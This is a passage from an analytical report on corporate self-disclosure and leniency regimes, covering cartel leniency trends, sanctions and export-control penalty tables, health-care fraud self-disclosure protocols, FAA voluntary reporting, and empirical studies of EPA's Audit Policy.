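| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

The figures exclude the United States, where JD Supra also described a multi-year decline in companies coming forward before the 2022 revision. The pandemic explains part of the drop in 2020, because authorities carried out 64% fewer surprise inspections that year and companies had less to fear from staying silent. But applications had fallen by about a third before the pandemic began.

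One hopeful explanation is that there were fewer cartels left to report. The OECD notes that some of the largest cartel fines ever came between 2016 and 2018 and may have deterred other cartels. Lapenta considers this too optimistic, citing US and EU studies that suggest the share of cartels escaping detection has stayed high and fairly stable, though those studies rest on strong assumptions. It also seems unlikely that deterrence weakened quickly enough for applications to nearly double between 2021 and 2023.

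Another explanation is that private damages claims have made confession more expensive. A 2014 EU directive made it easier for victims to sue, and an immunity applicant is often an easy first target because it rarely appeals the decision against it. In the original two-company example, doubling the damages from $3 million to $6 million raises the level of distrust needed for a confession from 7% to 36%.

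The evidence that private damages claims discourage leniency applications is mixed. Lapenta found that applications fell in most of nine EU countries that had recently introduced private enforcement. In some of them, however, the decline had started earlier, and the US saw a similar decline without changing its rules on damages. In a laboratory experiment by Bodnar and colleagues (2021), groups of three sellers applied for leniency less often when victims could sue, and their cartels became more stable, but the drop in applications was not statistically significant.

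Authorities may also have relied too heavily on confessions. Between 2006 and 2017, all but two of the Commission's cartel investigations began with an immunity applicant, according to a review that Lapenta cites. If leniency cases take staff away from finding cartels independently, companies have less reason to confess. In the two-company example, cutting the authority's own chance of finding the cartel from 20% to 10% raises the level of distrust needed for a company to confess from 7% to 25%. In Harrington and Chang's (2015) model, leniency reduces the number of cartels if other enforcement stays as strong, but can increase it if the program takes too many resources from that enforcement.

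Lapenta thinks none of these explanations is enough on its own, and their importance may vary by country. Applications to the European Commission seem to have recovered earlier than those to most other authorities. A&O Shearman reports that a senior Commission official said they rose in 2023 for the third year in a row.

The US has responded by paying insiders to report. In July 2025 the Antitrust Division and the Postal Service started a program that offers whistleblowers 15% to 30% of the money collected in cases worth at least $1 million. The first award, $1 million in January 2026, went to a person who reported bid-rigging at an online used-car auction company, according to National Law Review's *DOJ's Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026). Mondaq's *DOJ's First Antitrust Whistleblower Payout Signals A New Enforcement Playbook* argues that companies now have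 to report before their own employees do, as well as before their rivals. A division official described a "frenzy" of people coming forward but did not say how many.

The program covers only violations that harm the Postal Service, so it excludes many cartels. In September 2025 the same official also suggested that leniency applicants might soon have to testify before a grand jury and, if necessary, at trial, according to Mondaq's *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment*. Their testimony would help prosecutors convict the other members of a cartel, but requiring it would make confessing more burdensome just as the division is trying to attract more confessions.

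## Self-disclosure in export control, health care and aviation

Exporters, hospitals and airlines usually break rules without co-conspirators who might report them first, so their regulators have to encourage disclosure in other ways. The Treasury publishes a penalty table that cuts the starting penalty by at least half for companies that disclose. Health care regulators charge disclosers a lower multiple of the money they wrongly received. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mainly wants to learn about hazards before they cause a crash, so it keeps reports confidential and normally waives punishment.

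### Four possible penalties for one sale

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces US economic sanctions, which restrict dealings with listed people, companies and countries. Under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2017), the base penalty depends on whether the company disclosed the violation and whether OFAC considers it egregious.

Suppose the coatings factory sells $1 million of marine paint to a foreign shipyard and later learns that the owner is under sanctions. Its base penalty would be one of four amounts:

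| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| The factory disclosed | $188,850 | $1 million |
| The factory did not disclose | $377,700 | $2 million |

In the right-hand column, the penalty starts from the legal maximum, and disclosure halves it. For most sanctions programs, that maximum is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased* explains that in the left-hand column, a company that stayed silent starts from a scheduled amount that depends on the size of the sale, while one that disclosed starts from half the sale's value. This sale reaches the caps on both figures. OFAC (2025) set the current dollar amounts, which also apply in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the usual inflation adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation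 Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

OFAC promised in 2009 that disclosure would lower the base penalty by at least half. The reduction can be larger for smaller sales because the penalty schedule rounds up. For example, a $60,000 sale has a scheduled amount of $100,000, but disclosure lowers the base to $30,000, half the sale's value, which is a 70% reduction.

Whether OFAC calls the violation egregious affects the penalty more than disclosure does. The factory would owe more for an egregious violation that it disclosed than for an ordinary one that it hid. Even so, this uncertainty does less damage than uncertainty about the Justice Department's decisions. Disclosure halves the penalty in both columns, so without collateral costs the factory does better by reporting whenever its chance of being caught exceeds 50%, whatever the odds of an egregious finding.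 (This assumes that reporting doesn't change those odds.)

A threshold of 50% is still high, and cooperation credit raises it. OFAC generally takes 25% to 40% off the base penalty of a company that did not disclose but cooperated substantially. With 40% off, the factory would pay $226,620 for an ordinary violation if it were caught. The threshold would then rise to 83%, unless the factory also earned a reduction for cooperating after its disclosure.

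A bank that blocks or rejects an exporter's payment under the sanctions rules must report it to OFAC, and the exporter then gets no credit for disclosing the same violation.

The caps apply to each violation separately. If the factory had shipped the paint in ten lots of $100,000 and OFAC counted each as an ordinary violation, the base penalty after disclosure would be $500,000 instead of $188,850. Many small transactions can therefore lead to a large penalty. In February 2026 IMG Academy, a sports school in Florida, agreed to pay $1.72 million, or about $19,000 per violation, for 89 apparent violations involving tuition and other payments from two sanctioned people. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) reports that OFAC found that the school had not disclosed the violations but that they were not egregious.

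### A higher penalty for deliberate silence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods and technology. BIS fined Bosch $36 million, while prosecutors declined to charge the company. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor if it receives the report before the government has learned of the violation from another source and opened an inquiry.

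In June 2022 BIS began resolving minor cases within 60 days so its staff could concentrate on serious ones. WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy* reports that BIS saw no material change in the number of disclosures afterward. BIS then announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can increase the penalty.

BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) put its disclosure policies into regulation. BIS now invites companies to combine minor violations in a short quarterly report, and assigns an agent and a lawyer to each potentially significant case. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, said companies that choose to stay silent should know "they risk incurring concrete costs" (Gibson Dunn, *BIS Final Rule on Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines*).

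Suppose a violation carries a $1 million penalty and disclosure would halve it. A company with a 40% chance of being caught saves $100,000 on average by staying silent. If BIS raises the penalty by 50% for deliberate silence, staying silent costs $600,000 on average and disclosing still costs $500,000. Disclosure is then cheaper whenever the chance of being caught exceeds 33%, down from 50%. BIS achieves this without offering a larger discount, which would weaken deterrence.

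But the surcharge applies only to a company that knew about its violation. A company that never checked its exports still faces $1 million, while one that checked, found a violation and kept quiet faces $1.5 million. This gives companies a reason not to check, as in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model of environmental audits. BIS must also prove that the silence was deliberate. The best evidence would be a memo in which managers discussed disclosure and rejected it, so some companies may avoid writing one.

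Disclosure can also delay shipments. According to Gibson Dunn, anyone who wants to re-export an item covered by a self-disclosure, or transfer it abroad, needs a license from BIS. For an exporter whose customer is waiting for spare parts, the delay may cost more than the penalty.

### What a health care provider pays to disclose

A clinic that knowingly submits false bills to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. It can also lose the right to bill federal health programs, which could put it out of business. Since 1998, the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS-OIG) has offered a way to settle potential fraud, which it describes in *Health Care Fraud Self-Disclosure*.

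*OIG's Health Care Fraud Self-Disclosure Protocol* (2021) sets the usual minimum payment at 1.5 times the loss. Under the protocol, HHS-OIG also presumes that it will not require an integrity agreement, which is a set of compliance duties that it supervises. In all 330 protocol settlements between 2016 and 2020, HHS-OIG imposed no such duties and gave up its discretionary power to exclude the provider.

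The clinic has to investigate itself, either before reporting or within 90 days afterwards, and calculate the loss. It can review every affected claim or a random sample of at least 100. If the sample shows an average overpayment of $50 and the problem affected 20,000 claims, the estimated loss is $1 million. The clinic cannot subtract any underpayments it finds. It must name the laws it may have broken and acknowledge a potential violation, and HHS-OIG may remove it from the protocol if it disputes that there was one.

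A clinic already under investigation can still use the protocol if it acts in good faith. EPA would normally refuse credit in that situation.

In October 2026 the Justice Department and the health department added a six-month pilot program for civil violations that the government does not yet know about. Companies pay 1.25 to 1.6 times a base amount, depending on factors such as how early they report and whether senior leaders were involved. For a $1 million loss, the clinic's options compare as follows:

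| What happens | Payment | What the payment settles |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic refunds the money as a billing error | $1 million | The overpayment only |
| It uses the HHS-OIG protocol | Usually at least $1.5 million | HHS-OIG's own penalties and discretionary exclusion |
| It uses the pilot | $1.25 million to $1.6 million | False Claims Act liability and several health department sanctions |
| The government finds the fraud and settles | About $2 million | Whatever the parties negotiate |
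| The government wins in court | $3 million, plus penalties | The court case |

The last two rows reflect the law's triple damages and the department's habit of settling for double, which National Law Review's *DOJ and HHS Unveil New False Claims Act Self-Disclosure Initiative* describes. These payments alone give the clinic only a weak incentive to disclose. If it expects a $2 million settlement after being caught, paying $1.5 million makes sense only if its chance of being caught is above 75%. But if being caught would also mean exclusion and a further $10 million loss, the threshold falls to 12.5%.

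The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf, so whistleblowers can raise a company's chance of being caught. The protocol does not remove that risk. According to National Law Review's *DOJ, HHS Announce One-Stop Shop for Companies* (2026), HHS-OIG cannot release a company from False Claims Act liability, and whistleblowers can sue even after a disclosure.

### When the law already requires a refund

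Health care providers must report and return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, or by the due date of the related cost report if that is later. Keeping the money past the deadline can itself create liability under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's 2026 Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

The clinic therefore chooses only how to describe the overpayment. It can call it an error and refund $1 million, or report potential fraud and pay at least $1.5 million. HHS-OIG does not accept simple errors into the protocol, so a clinic whose staff made an innocent mistake should refund the money as an error. A clinic whose manager knew the bills were false has the same financial reason to call them a mistake, but the refund would not settle the fraud if a former employee later produced the manager's emails.

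A timely submission to HHS-OIG's self-disclosure protocol suspends the refund deadline until the parties settle or the provider leaves the protocol. Without that pause, the provider might have to refund the money before it knew how much it owed.

### Which office to tell

Since October 15, 2026, HHS-OIG's self-disclosure protocol has excluded federal crimes. A provider that suspects one must report it to the Justice Department's National Fraud Enforcement Division, and that report also earns the protocol's benefits without a second filing. But a provider that reports only to HHS-OIG generally can't get a declination.

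The provider must therefore decide whether its conduct was criminal before it has all the facts. National Law Review's *A More Unified Path to Self-Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a kickback, a payment in return for patient referrals, which can be both a crime and a civil violation. A company that chooses the civil route and later finds evidence of a crime may have lost its chance of a declination. Prosecutors also encourage companies to report before they finish investigating, while HHS-OIG expects the report to include the findings.

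The pilot, announced a week later, closed part of the gap by offering a civil release under the False Claims Act without requiring the company to admit facts. Its discount is less of a change, because only the lower part of its range is new. National Law Review's *New DOJ-HHS Pilot Offers Health Care Companies a Limited-Time Path* notes that recent False Claims Act settlements after self-disclosure generally fell between 1.5 and 1.6 times the loss. It also notes that the announcement did not define the base amount for the multiplier.

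The missing definition matters most for kickbacks. Suppose a laboratory pays a doctor $50,000 for referrals that lead to $2 million in Medicare payments. The government usually treats the whole $2 million as its loss. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ And HHS Expand Healthcare Self-Disclosure With New Civil Pilot* (2026) reports that under the pilot the government will consider both the size of the kickback and the revenue it produced. The laboratory would pay $62,500 to $80,000 if the payment were based on the kickback alone, and $2.5 million to $3.2 million if it were based on the full revenue.

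The DOJ and HHS healthcare self-disclosure pilot accepts only complete submissions and runs until April 22, 2027, so a company that discovers a problem in March 2027 may not finish its investigation in time. Legal 500's *DOJ And HHS Launch Healthcare Self-Disclosure Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the agencies say the pilot is not for "illegitimate businesses" that knowingly defraud the government. The agencies have not said how they will distinguish such a business from one whose executives took part in a fraud.

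The older protocol has a longer record, mostly of payments. HHS-OIG resolved more than 2,200 disclosures between 1998 and 2020 and recovered over $870 million, an average of roughly $395,000 each. Settlements can take more than a year. The medical provider TVH disclosed invalid diagnosis codes in 2024 and settled in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026). The government credited TVH with correcting the problem promptly and reporting it thoroughly.

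These figures don't measure whether disclosers billed correctly afterwards. HHS-OIG reasons that a company that reports in good faith typically has an effective compliance program, so it needs no integrity agreement. This assumption about which companies disclose may be right, but HHS-OIG has fewer ways to check it without the agreements.

### Aviation reports as warnings

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA so that such warnings could reach other airlines.

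A reduced fine would have done little to spread the United crew's warning. The crew had not set out to break a rule, and other pilots needed to know that the approach instructions were confusing. The FAA has since created two programs that apply this reasoning to violations, one for companies and one for employees.

Under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline or other certified company that reports its own violation normally receives a letter of correction instead of a civil penalty. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the company must notify the FAA immediately, before the agency learns of it from someone else. It must also stop the violation at once and propose a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. Federal rules allow the agency to keep the reports from the public.

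The Aviation Safety Action Program covers employees such as pilots and mechanics. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may be the only person who knows why it happened, and has reason to fear punishment from both the FAA and the airline. The program therefore depends on an agreement between the FAA, the employer and usually the union. A committee with a member from each party reviews employees' reports and can recommend retraining or a change in procedure. If the committee accepts a pilot's report, the FAA does not fine the pilot or suspend their license, and the employer limits its discipline as agreed. The program excludes crimes, drug and alcohol use, deliberate falsification and intentional disregard for safety.

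Employees stop reporting if they doubt this protection. Between 2006 and 2008, pilot programs at several airlines, including Delta and American, lapsed after the companies and unions failed to agree on discipline.

### Whether anyone fixed the problem

The company program failed at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline accepted the disclosure and let the planes fly uninspected for days, although the program required airlines to stop violations immediately. Later inspections revealed cracks in several of the planes.

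The case became public because FAA inspectors complained to Congress. The FAA then proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. In 2008 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General criticized the local FAA office for being too close to the airline and for accepting repeated disclosures without making sure Southwest had fixed the underlying problem. The FAA tightened its rules in 2009.

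The Inspector General reviewed the program again in 2014 and found that the tighter rules had not solved the problem. FAA inspectors did not always confirm that an airline had found the cause of a violation or that its fix had worked, and the agency made little use of the disclosures to look for wider risks.

The employee program had a similar weakness. In 2009 the Inspector General found that unclear guidance had left it open to misuse as an amnesty, and that the FAA was not analyzing reports nationally. Airlines held most of the detailed information, partly because confidentiality had encouraged employees to provide it. The FAA was already building a system that pools anonymous data from many airlines, but in 2013 the Inspector General reported that FAA field inspectors had only limited access to it.

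These audits examined how the FAA handled reports. They do not establish how many accidents the programs prevented, which would be hard to measure because airline accidents are rare and many other safety measures changed over the same years.

### Penalty relief compared with confidentiality

A full waiver of penalties weakens deterrence less in aviation than in the other regimes. Kaplow and Shavell's objection to full waivers applies only when the violator gains from breaking the law. A pilot gains nothing by misreading an altitude, and risks dying in a crash. The objection applies better to an airline that saves money by postponing inspections, so excluding deliberate violations matters more in the company program. A seller can profit from a sanctions violation, and other exporters learn less from it than people in aviation learn from each other's errors, so a partial reduction in penalties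 makes more sense for sanctions violations.

Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to check how an agency handles disclosures. OFAC publishes its settlements, so outsiders can compare its decisions with its penalty table, but they can seldom check whether the FAA insisted on a repair. At Southwest it had not, and this came out only because dissenting inspectors revealed it. A confidential program therefore needs an auditor who can read the reports.

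| Program | Who reports | What the authority forgives | What it excludes | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and export control | The company | At least half the base penalty at the Treasury; an amount that varies by case at Commerce | Violations the government already knows about | The agency, which publishes settlements |
| Health care (HHS-OIG protocol) | The provider or supplier | Damages above about 1.5 times the loss, and usually discretionary exclusion | Simple errors and, since October 2026, crimes | HHS-OIG and the Justice Department; the public can request records |
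| Aviation, companies | The airline or other certified company | The civil penalty | Deliberate violations and those the FAA already knows about | The FAA; normally not the public |
| Aviation, employees | The pilot, mechanic or other employee | FAA penalties and, as agreed, company discipline | Crimes, substance abuse, falsification and intentional disregard for safety | A committee of the FAA, the employer and usually the union |

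## Whether the programs increased reporting

An agency can count the companies that report themselves. It can't count those that stayed silent, or say how many would have reported without a program. The yearly figures in EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) illustrate the difficulty. The disclosures in this table include audit agreements with new owners:

| Fiscal year | Disclosures | Facilities covered | On-site inspections | Civil cases concluded | Criminal cases opened |
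|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 542 | 931 | 9,462 | 2,354 | 170 |
| 2017 | 546 | 1,062 | 8,868 | 1,975 | 115 |
| 2018 | 532 | 1,561 | 7,998 | 1,812 | 129 |
| 2019 | 635 | 1,901 | 8,173 | 1,676 | 170 |
| 2020 | 575 | 787 | 3,201 | 1,600 | 247 |
| 2021 | 665 | 755 | 3,305 | 1,613 | 123 |
| 2022 | 601 | 942 | 5,940 | 1,647 | 118 |
| 2023 | 599 | 878 | 7,802 | 1,792 | 199 |
| 2024 | 527 | 540 | 8,611 | 1,851 | 200 |
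| 2025 | 538 | 957 | 8,296 | 2,127 | 187 |

The number of disclosures was almost the same at the end of the decade as at the beginning. The number of facilities varied far more, because one company can disclose violations at hundreds of sites at once. The average disclosure covered three facilities in 2019 and one in 2024. A few large companies auditing all their plants could account for most of that difference.

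Disclosures did not rise and fall with inspections from year to year, although they should have if fear of inspectors drove the changes. Inspections fell by 61% in 2020, when the pandemic began, but disclosures fell by only 9%. Disclosures peaked in 2021, while inspections were still close to their low. Disclosures were lowest in 2024, when EPA carried out more inspections than in any year since 2017. The numbers of civil and criminal cases don't track disclosures closely either.

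This is weak evidence against a link between enforcement and disclosure. EPA's off-site checks, which include reviews of company records, rose from 816 in 2019 to 7,980 in 2021, although part of the rise came from a change in how the agency classified them. Inspectors can often find a missing form without visiting the plant. A company may also disclose because of an inspection two years earlier, and an enforcement case that EPA concludes this year may have begun long before.

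The counts also lack a baseline. *EPA's Audit Policy Spells Success for Corporate Users, EPA, the Public* (Stoner and Gibson 1999) explains that EPA regularly reduced penalties for companies that came forward even before it adopted the Audit Policy in 1995. Some of the policy's users would therefore have reported anyway. EPA also offered the policy nationwide at once, so there was no similar group of companies without it to compare them with.

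Participation did grow over the longer term. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, or about 500 a year. From 2016 to 2025 the average was about 1,030 a year. But in the meantime EPA had extended the disclosure deadline, added special terms for new owners and built an online portal that closes simple cases automatically. The penalty waiver hardly changed, so it is not an obvious explanation for the growth.

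State audit privilege and immunity laws offer a better comparison because some states passed them and others did not. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that these laws had no impact on self-auditing or disclosure, according to the title of an article that Stoner and Gibson cite. Stoner coauthored that article and worked at EPA, which opposed the laws. The states that passed the laws may also have differed from the others in ways that affected disclosure.

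### Whether inspections lead companies to disclose

Researchers have learned more by asking which companies disclose. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) assembled comprehensive data on Audit Policy disclosures and found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently been inspected, if regulators had brought an enforcement action against them, or if EPA had targeted them through a compliance incentive program. An earlier version of the study, *Turning Themselves In*, also considered legal protections, pressure from the local community and the characteristics of the organization.

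In a compliance incentive program, EPA invites a group of companies to audit themselves and disclose what they find, often with a warning. Toffel and Short quote an EPA letter to small steel mills that presented disclosure as a chance to comply before EPA and the states began inspecting such mills more often. Companies that respond to such a letter are responding partly to the threat of inspection.

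Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that hazardous waste facilities that inspectors visited frequently were more likely to disclose violations than those with a low chance of inspection.

Stretesky, in *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws*, reached the opposite conclusion. He compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 companies drawn at random from those that EPA had caught breaking the same six laws. He then estimated how each factor changed the odds that a violation came to light through disclosure instead of through EPA. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference:

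| Factor | Companies EPA caught | Companies that disclosed | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per facility in the previous two years | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.16) |
| Enforcement actions against the company in the previous two years | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.82 (0.64 to 1.04) |
| In an industry that EPA targeted with letters about the policy | 7% | 31% | 3.37 (2.02 to 5.62) |
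| Company size (an index of sales and employees) | −0.53 | 0.56 | 2.58 (1.97 to 3.38) |
| Violated the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | 8% | 58% | 13.64 (8.71 to 21.35) |

The disclosers had received more than twice as many inspections per facility. But they were also larger and much more likely to have broken the right-to-know act, usually by failing to file a form about toxic releases. Once Stretesky adjusted for these and other differences, past inspections and enforcement actions no longer distinguished the two groups. He concluded that more enforcement would do little to increase self-policing.

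The choice of comparison group could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose that inspectors often visit 1,000 factories with hidden violations and rarely visit another 1,000. In the first group, 40 factories disclose and EPA catches 80. In the second, 10 disclose and EPA catches 20. Frequent inspection has made both disclosure and detection four times as common, so disclosures account for a third of the violations that came to light in each group. A researcher who compared disclosers only with companies that EPA caught, as Stretesky did, would find an odds ratio of 1 and miss the increase in disclosure.

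The unit of study matters too. Short and Toffel studied facilities, whereas Stretesky averaged inspections over all of a company's facilities. If inspectors visit one of a company's 50 plants twice, the company's average is 0.04 inspections per plant. If the plant's manager then discloses a violation for fear of a third visit, the disclosure would count as coming from a heavily inspected plant in a study of facilities, but from a rarely inspected company in a study of companies.

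Stretesky's adjustment for the type of violation may also hide some of the effect of inspections. If an inspection prompts companies to look for missing forms and report them, adjusting for whether the violation was a missing form removes part of that effect.

Fear of being caught may not be why inspected facilities disclosed more violations in the facility studies. Inspectors tend to visit large plants and those with poor records, which have more violations to disclose. An inspection can also teach a manager what the law requires.

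A study by Stretesky and Gabriel (2005), summarized by Toffel and Short, also compared disclosers with companies that regulators had caught, but it covered only Clean Air Act violations. In that study, companies in industries and regions with high inspection levels were more likely to disclose. In Stretesky's larger study, the corresponding odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.07. Both studies used the same kind of comparison group, so that choice can't fully explain the larger study's result. Inspections may matter more for air pollution than for right-to-know violations, which made up most of the larger study's disclosures.

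Together, the studies make it likely that inspections encourage some disclosures. Short and Toffel's and Stafford's findings address this more directly, while Stretesky's design is better suited to explaining which violations are disclosed and which are detected. His results do not support his broader conclusion that actual enforcement is not an important motive for companies.

The effect of EPA's letters is equally hard to judge. The odds ratio fell from 3.37 to 1.78 when Stretesky compared companies within the same industry, and the interval, 0.77 to 4.13, no longer ruled out the possibility that the letters had no effect. But EPA had chosen the recipients largely by industry, so whether a company received a letter varied little within an industry. He also found that smaller companies responded more to the letters than large ones, perhaps because large companies already knew about the policy.

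In August 1998 EPA wrote to about 1,000 industrial organic chemical facilities, inviting them to audit themselves and report any violations by the end of January. It received about 45 disclosures, according to Stoner and Gibson. Many covered several facilities, so probably more than 4.5% of the facilities took part, but most seem to have disclosed nothing. Some may have had nothing to report. If EPA had sent the letters to a randomly chosen half of the industry, it could have measured how many disclosures the letters produced.

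### What companies chose to disclose

If the coatings factory had both a leaking tank and an unfiled chemical inventory form, the evidence suggests that it would be far more likely to report the unfiled form. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations from 137 Audit Policy cases between 1994 and 1999 with violations that EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed but 17% of those EPA found.

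A missing report can be more dangerous than a small leak, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines, using the amount EPA proposed before any discount for disclosure. These are the averages per violation, with EPA's administrative cases as the comparison:

| Law | Violations that companies disclosed | Violations that EPA found |
|---|---|---|
| All laws | $5,674 | $17,800 |
| Right-to-know act | $6,825 | $13,847 |
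| Toxic substances | $9,672 | $40,522 |
| Hazardous waste | $468 | $20,537 |
| Clean water | $1,320 | $12,912 |

Disclosed violations therefore seem to have been less serious, even among violations of the same law. But for two sections of the right-to-know act, which require companies to tell local authorities about chemicals on their sites, disclosers faced higher average fines.

Three cases accounted for 1,493 of the roughly 3,400 violations. In one of them, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of those violations, 511 were failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. But when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only one violation per case, reporting failures still made up more than 70% of the total. The difference in fines also held in cases with a single violation.

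These reports had some value. Firefighters need to know if a building contains acid, and Stoner and Gibson argue that accurate records help emergency crews. They also count 73 disclosed violations from the policy's first three years that involved unpermitted activities, such as releasing pollutants or storing waste unlawfully. A Minnesota company, for example, disclosed that it had improperly stored more than 195 pounds of toxic PCBs, then disposed of them properly.

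Companies disclosed many paperwork violations but rarely disclosed serious ones involving pollution. They and their lawyers often complained that the Audit Policy offered too little, but Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that this alone would explain a shortage of disclosures of every kind, not the difference between the two.

They find the discount a better explanation. It covers only the gravity-based penalty, so it is worth less for pollution, which often saves a company more money than failing to file a form does. GTE saved $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity-based penalty was $2.38 million. Leaving collateral costs aside, disclosure was therefore financially worthwhile if GTE thought its chance of being caught was more than about 2%.

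In five of the seven other cases for which Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the figure, the economic benefit was 2% or less of the total. In the remaining two, it was about one-third and two-thirds. All seven companies had disclosed, so the figures can't show how penalties were divided in cases that companies did not disclose.

The cost of looking for violations may also matter. An employee can check in an afternoon whether a factory filed its inventory form, but to look for leaks at its Texas facilities, Occidental Petroleum had to monitor 140,000 points with sophisticated equipment. Pfaff and Sanchirico had no data on audit costs to test this explanation.

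Disclosing a reporting failure also carries less risk of a private lawsuit than disclosing illegal emissions. Private citizens generally can't sue a company over a reporting failure it has corrected and disclosed, but they may have a claim for harm caused by illegal emissions. The Audit Policy also excludes violations that did serious harm and most violations found through legally required monitoring, so EPA's rules account for some of the gap between paperwork and pollution disclosures.

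Another possibility is that companies disclose minor violations to distract regulators from major ones. This would work only if disclosure reduced scrutiny. Two studies found evidence that it does, though neither established whether the companies were hiding anything. Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities were less likely to be inspected after they disclosed, and that those with poor records benefited more. Toffel and Short also found reduced scrutiny under the Clean Air Act, but there the facilities with good records benefited most.

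Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed an experiment to test whether companies reported minor violations in the hope of fewer inspections. EPA could credibly announce in selected areas that disclosure would not affect future inspections. If companies there stopped reporting minor violations, that hope had probably been their motive.

The number of disclosures may also understate how much the policy changed behavior. If a company audits its pollution controls and fixes what it finds without telling anyone, the environment benefits but EPA has no disclosure to count. But reports of minor violations take staff time. Pfaff and Sanchirico compare EPA to a prosecutor who must respond to every confession and so has less time to investigate serious crimes.

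### What users told EPA

EPA's own evaluation relied partly on an anonymous questionnaire, which the agency sent in October 1998 to 252 companies that had used the policy. Fifty replied, and 44 of them (88%) said they would use the policy again, which is 17% of the companies EPA asked. Companies with a good experience had more reason to answer, though those that didn't reply may have been just as satisfied.

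EPA surveyed only companies that had disclosed, so the results don't show why others didn't. Stoner and Gibson report that most respondents already had a formal auditing program or management system. The policy may have given these companies a reason to report violations they were already finding, and many said it had encouraged them to improve their systems. Respondents' second most common reason for disclosing was to find and fix problems before EPA did. This supports the view that the threat of discovery matters, although the evidence is self-reported.

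The evaluation was more useful for finding faults in the policy's design. Many companies that disclosed too late for credit missed the original 10-day deadline by 11 days or less. They were willing to report but needed more time to decide. When EPA extended the deadline to 21 days in 2000, it could expect more disclosures to qualify, even if no additional companies came forward.

### Foreign bribery reports before and after 2016

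In a November 2017 speech, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that the Justice Department's foreign bribery unit had received 30 voluntary disclosures during the 18 months of the 2016 pilot program, compared with 18 in the previous 18 months.

That is an increase of two-thirds, but from a small number. If disclosures arrived independently and at a steady rate, two periods of this length would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. The increase may well be real, but chance could plausibly explain it.

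Even a real increase could have had other causes. When the department announced the pilot, it also said it was adding ten prosecutors to the unit, an increase of more than 50%, and that the FBI had created three new squads for foreign bribery cases. The offer of more lenient treatment therefore coincided with a greater threat of prosecution. The pilot was also temporary at first, so some companies may have hurried to report violations they would otherwise have reported later, which would have changed the timing of disclosures more than their total.

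To help separate these causes, the department could have compared bribery disclosures with reports of another corporate crime that the pilot did not cover. If both had risen by two-thirds, the pilot would probably not be the reason. Disclosures rose after the offer, but without such a comparison, the count does not show how many the offer produced.

The number of declinations is an even poorer measure of reporting, because it depends on what prosecutors decide and when. WilmerHale counted one declination with disgorgement in foreign bribery cases in 2025, but more than one company may have come forward that year. Some disclosures lead to settlements, some reveal no crime, and many take years to resolve. Extreme Networks, for example, reported in 2022 and received its agreement in 2026. Fewer declinations could mean that companies are reporting less, or that prosecutors are closing fewer cases.

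The Commerce Department saw no material change in disclosures after it promised to resolve minor export cases within 60 days, which suggests that better terms don't always bring more reports. That comparison also lacked a control group, so disclosures might have fallen without the promise.

### Credit when discovery is unlikely

None of these agencies has offered credit without also enforcing the law, so nobody has directly observed how many companies would report if they faced no threat of enforcement. EPA came closest in 2020 and 2021, when it did fewer than half as many on-site inspections as in 2019. Disclosures did not drop sharply, but companies knew that inspectors would return, and EPA was still checking records and imposing penalties.

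The GTE case suggests why companies might keep disclosing violations even when inspections fall. If a company has forgotten to file a form and disclosure would remove almost all of the penalty, even a 2% chance of being caught can be enough to make it disclose. A company that has saved a great deal by polluting needs a much stronger threat. Penalty reductions alone may therefore sustain reports of paperwork violations but not of serious ones.

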